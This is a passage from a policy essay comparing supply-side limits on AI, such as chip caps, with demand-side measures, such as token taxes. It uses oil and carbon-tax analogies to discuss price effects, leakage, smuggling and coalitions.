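| Durability | Weakens as other suppliers expand | Strengthens as producers cut back, but a government can repeal a tax |
| Leakage | To other suppliers, least while chip plants are full | To other buyers, most while chip plants are full |
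| Effect on price | Rises | Falls for sellers; rises for buyers under a tax |
| Producers' revenue | Rises for those who can still sell | Falls |
| Cost to beneficial use | High when it removes a general model or compute | High for a broad tax, low for a well-aimed ban or liability rule |
| Strength of evidence | Several real cases, none of which isolates the effect on demand | Mostly theory and other goods; the ChatGPT boycott measured switching |

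### Using both together

A government that limits both supply and demand can keep the price steady. Resources' *Partners, Not Rivals* illustrates this with a cut of 3 million barrels a day in both oil production and oil use. Either cut alone would reduce world consumption by less than that, because the price would change. Together they reduce it by the full 3 million barrels, because supply and demand fall equally and the price stays the same.

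For AI, if the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, removing 10 units reduces use by 5, and so does a 10-unit fall in demand. In the simple model, doing both reduces use by 10, the sum of the separate effects, although Prest describes this as a synergy. The advantage of combining them is that the price does not change, so other suppliers have no extra reason to expand and other buyers don't get cheaper AI.

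Research on carbon taxes finds that combining measures aimed at supply and demand can also cost less. Kortum and Weisbach simulate a region that taxes both the extraction and the use of fossil fuels and adjusts the taxes at its border. For the same cost, emissions fall two to three times as much as under conventional carbon taxes. The region's neighbours do nothing, as would be the case for a country that tries to limit AI alone. But the figure comes from a model of energy markets, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI.

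The AI equivalent might be a limit on new chips combined with a sales tax on tokens. In the earlier example, a worldwide cap raised the price of compute by about a third. With a tax equal to that increase, buyers would still pay the higher price, but the extra money would go to the government instead of chip owners. Chip owners would then have less money and less reason to lobby for a higher limit.

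A tax would not discourage smugglers, because they don't pay it. Someone with a hidden chip could charge almost the full price buyers pay. The reward for cheating would fall only if buyers were willing to pay less, so a cap would still need inspectors.

Demand measures are also hard to time. Chip plants were nearly full in 2026, when removing compute would have had the most effect and reducing demand the least. A government that wanted quick results would restrict supply first and add demand measures before new plants opened. But a temporary shortage makes AI expensive, and voters may not accept a new tax on top of high prices. Tax revenue could also weaken a government's commitment to reducing demand, because a country that pays for social programmes with an AI tax loses money when people use less AI.

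Other countries might still undo the effect. In *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*, Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2023) find that one simple version of their policy works well only if foreign producers respond little to the price, which a larger coalition can achieve. A coalition for AI would need to include the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Representative Ted Lieu, whom Mayer Brown considers the likely chair of a new House committee on AI, warns that blocking data centres at home would push them abroad.

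The comparison with fossil fuels is also limited because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so burning less fuel always helps, whereas the damage from AI depends much more on what people do with it and on which models exist. A tax that ended a tenth of all AI use would mostly eliminate summaries, drafts and experiments that were barely worth their price, while a criminal who expected to steal $1 million would still pay it. Criminal penalties and model safeguards are more promising against that kind of use, because penalties reduce the criminal's demand and safeguards reduce the supply of a specific capability, without making AI more expensive for everyone else.
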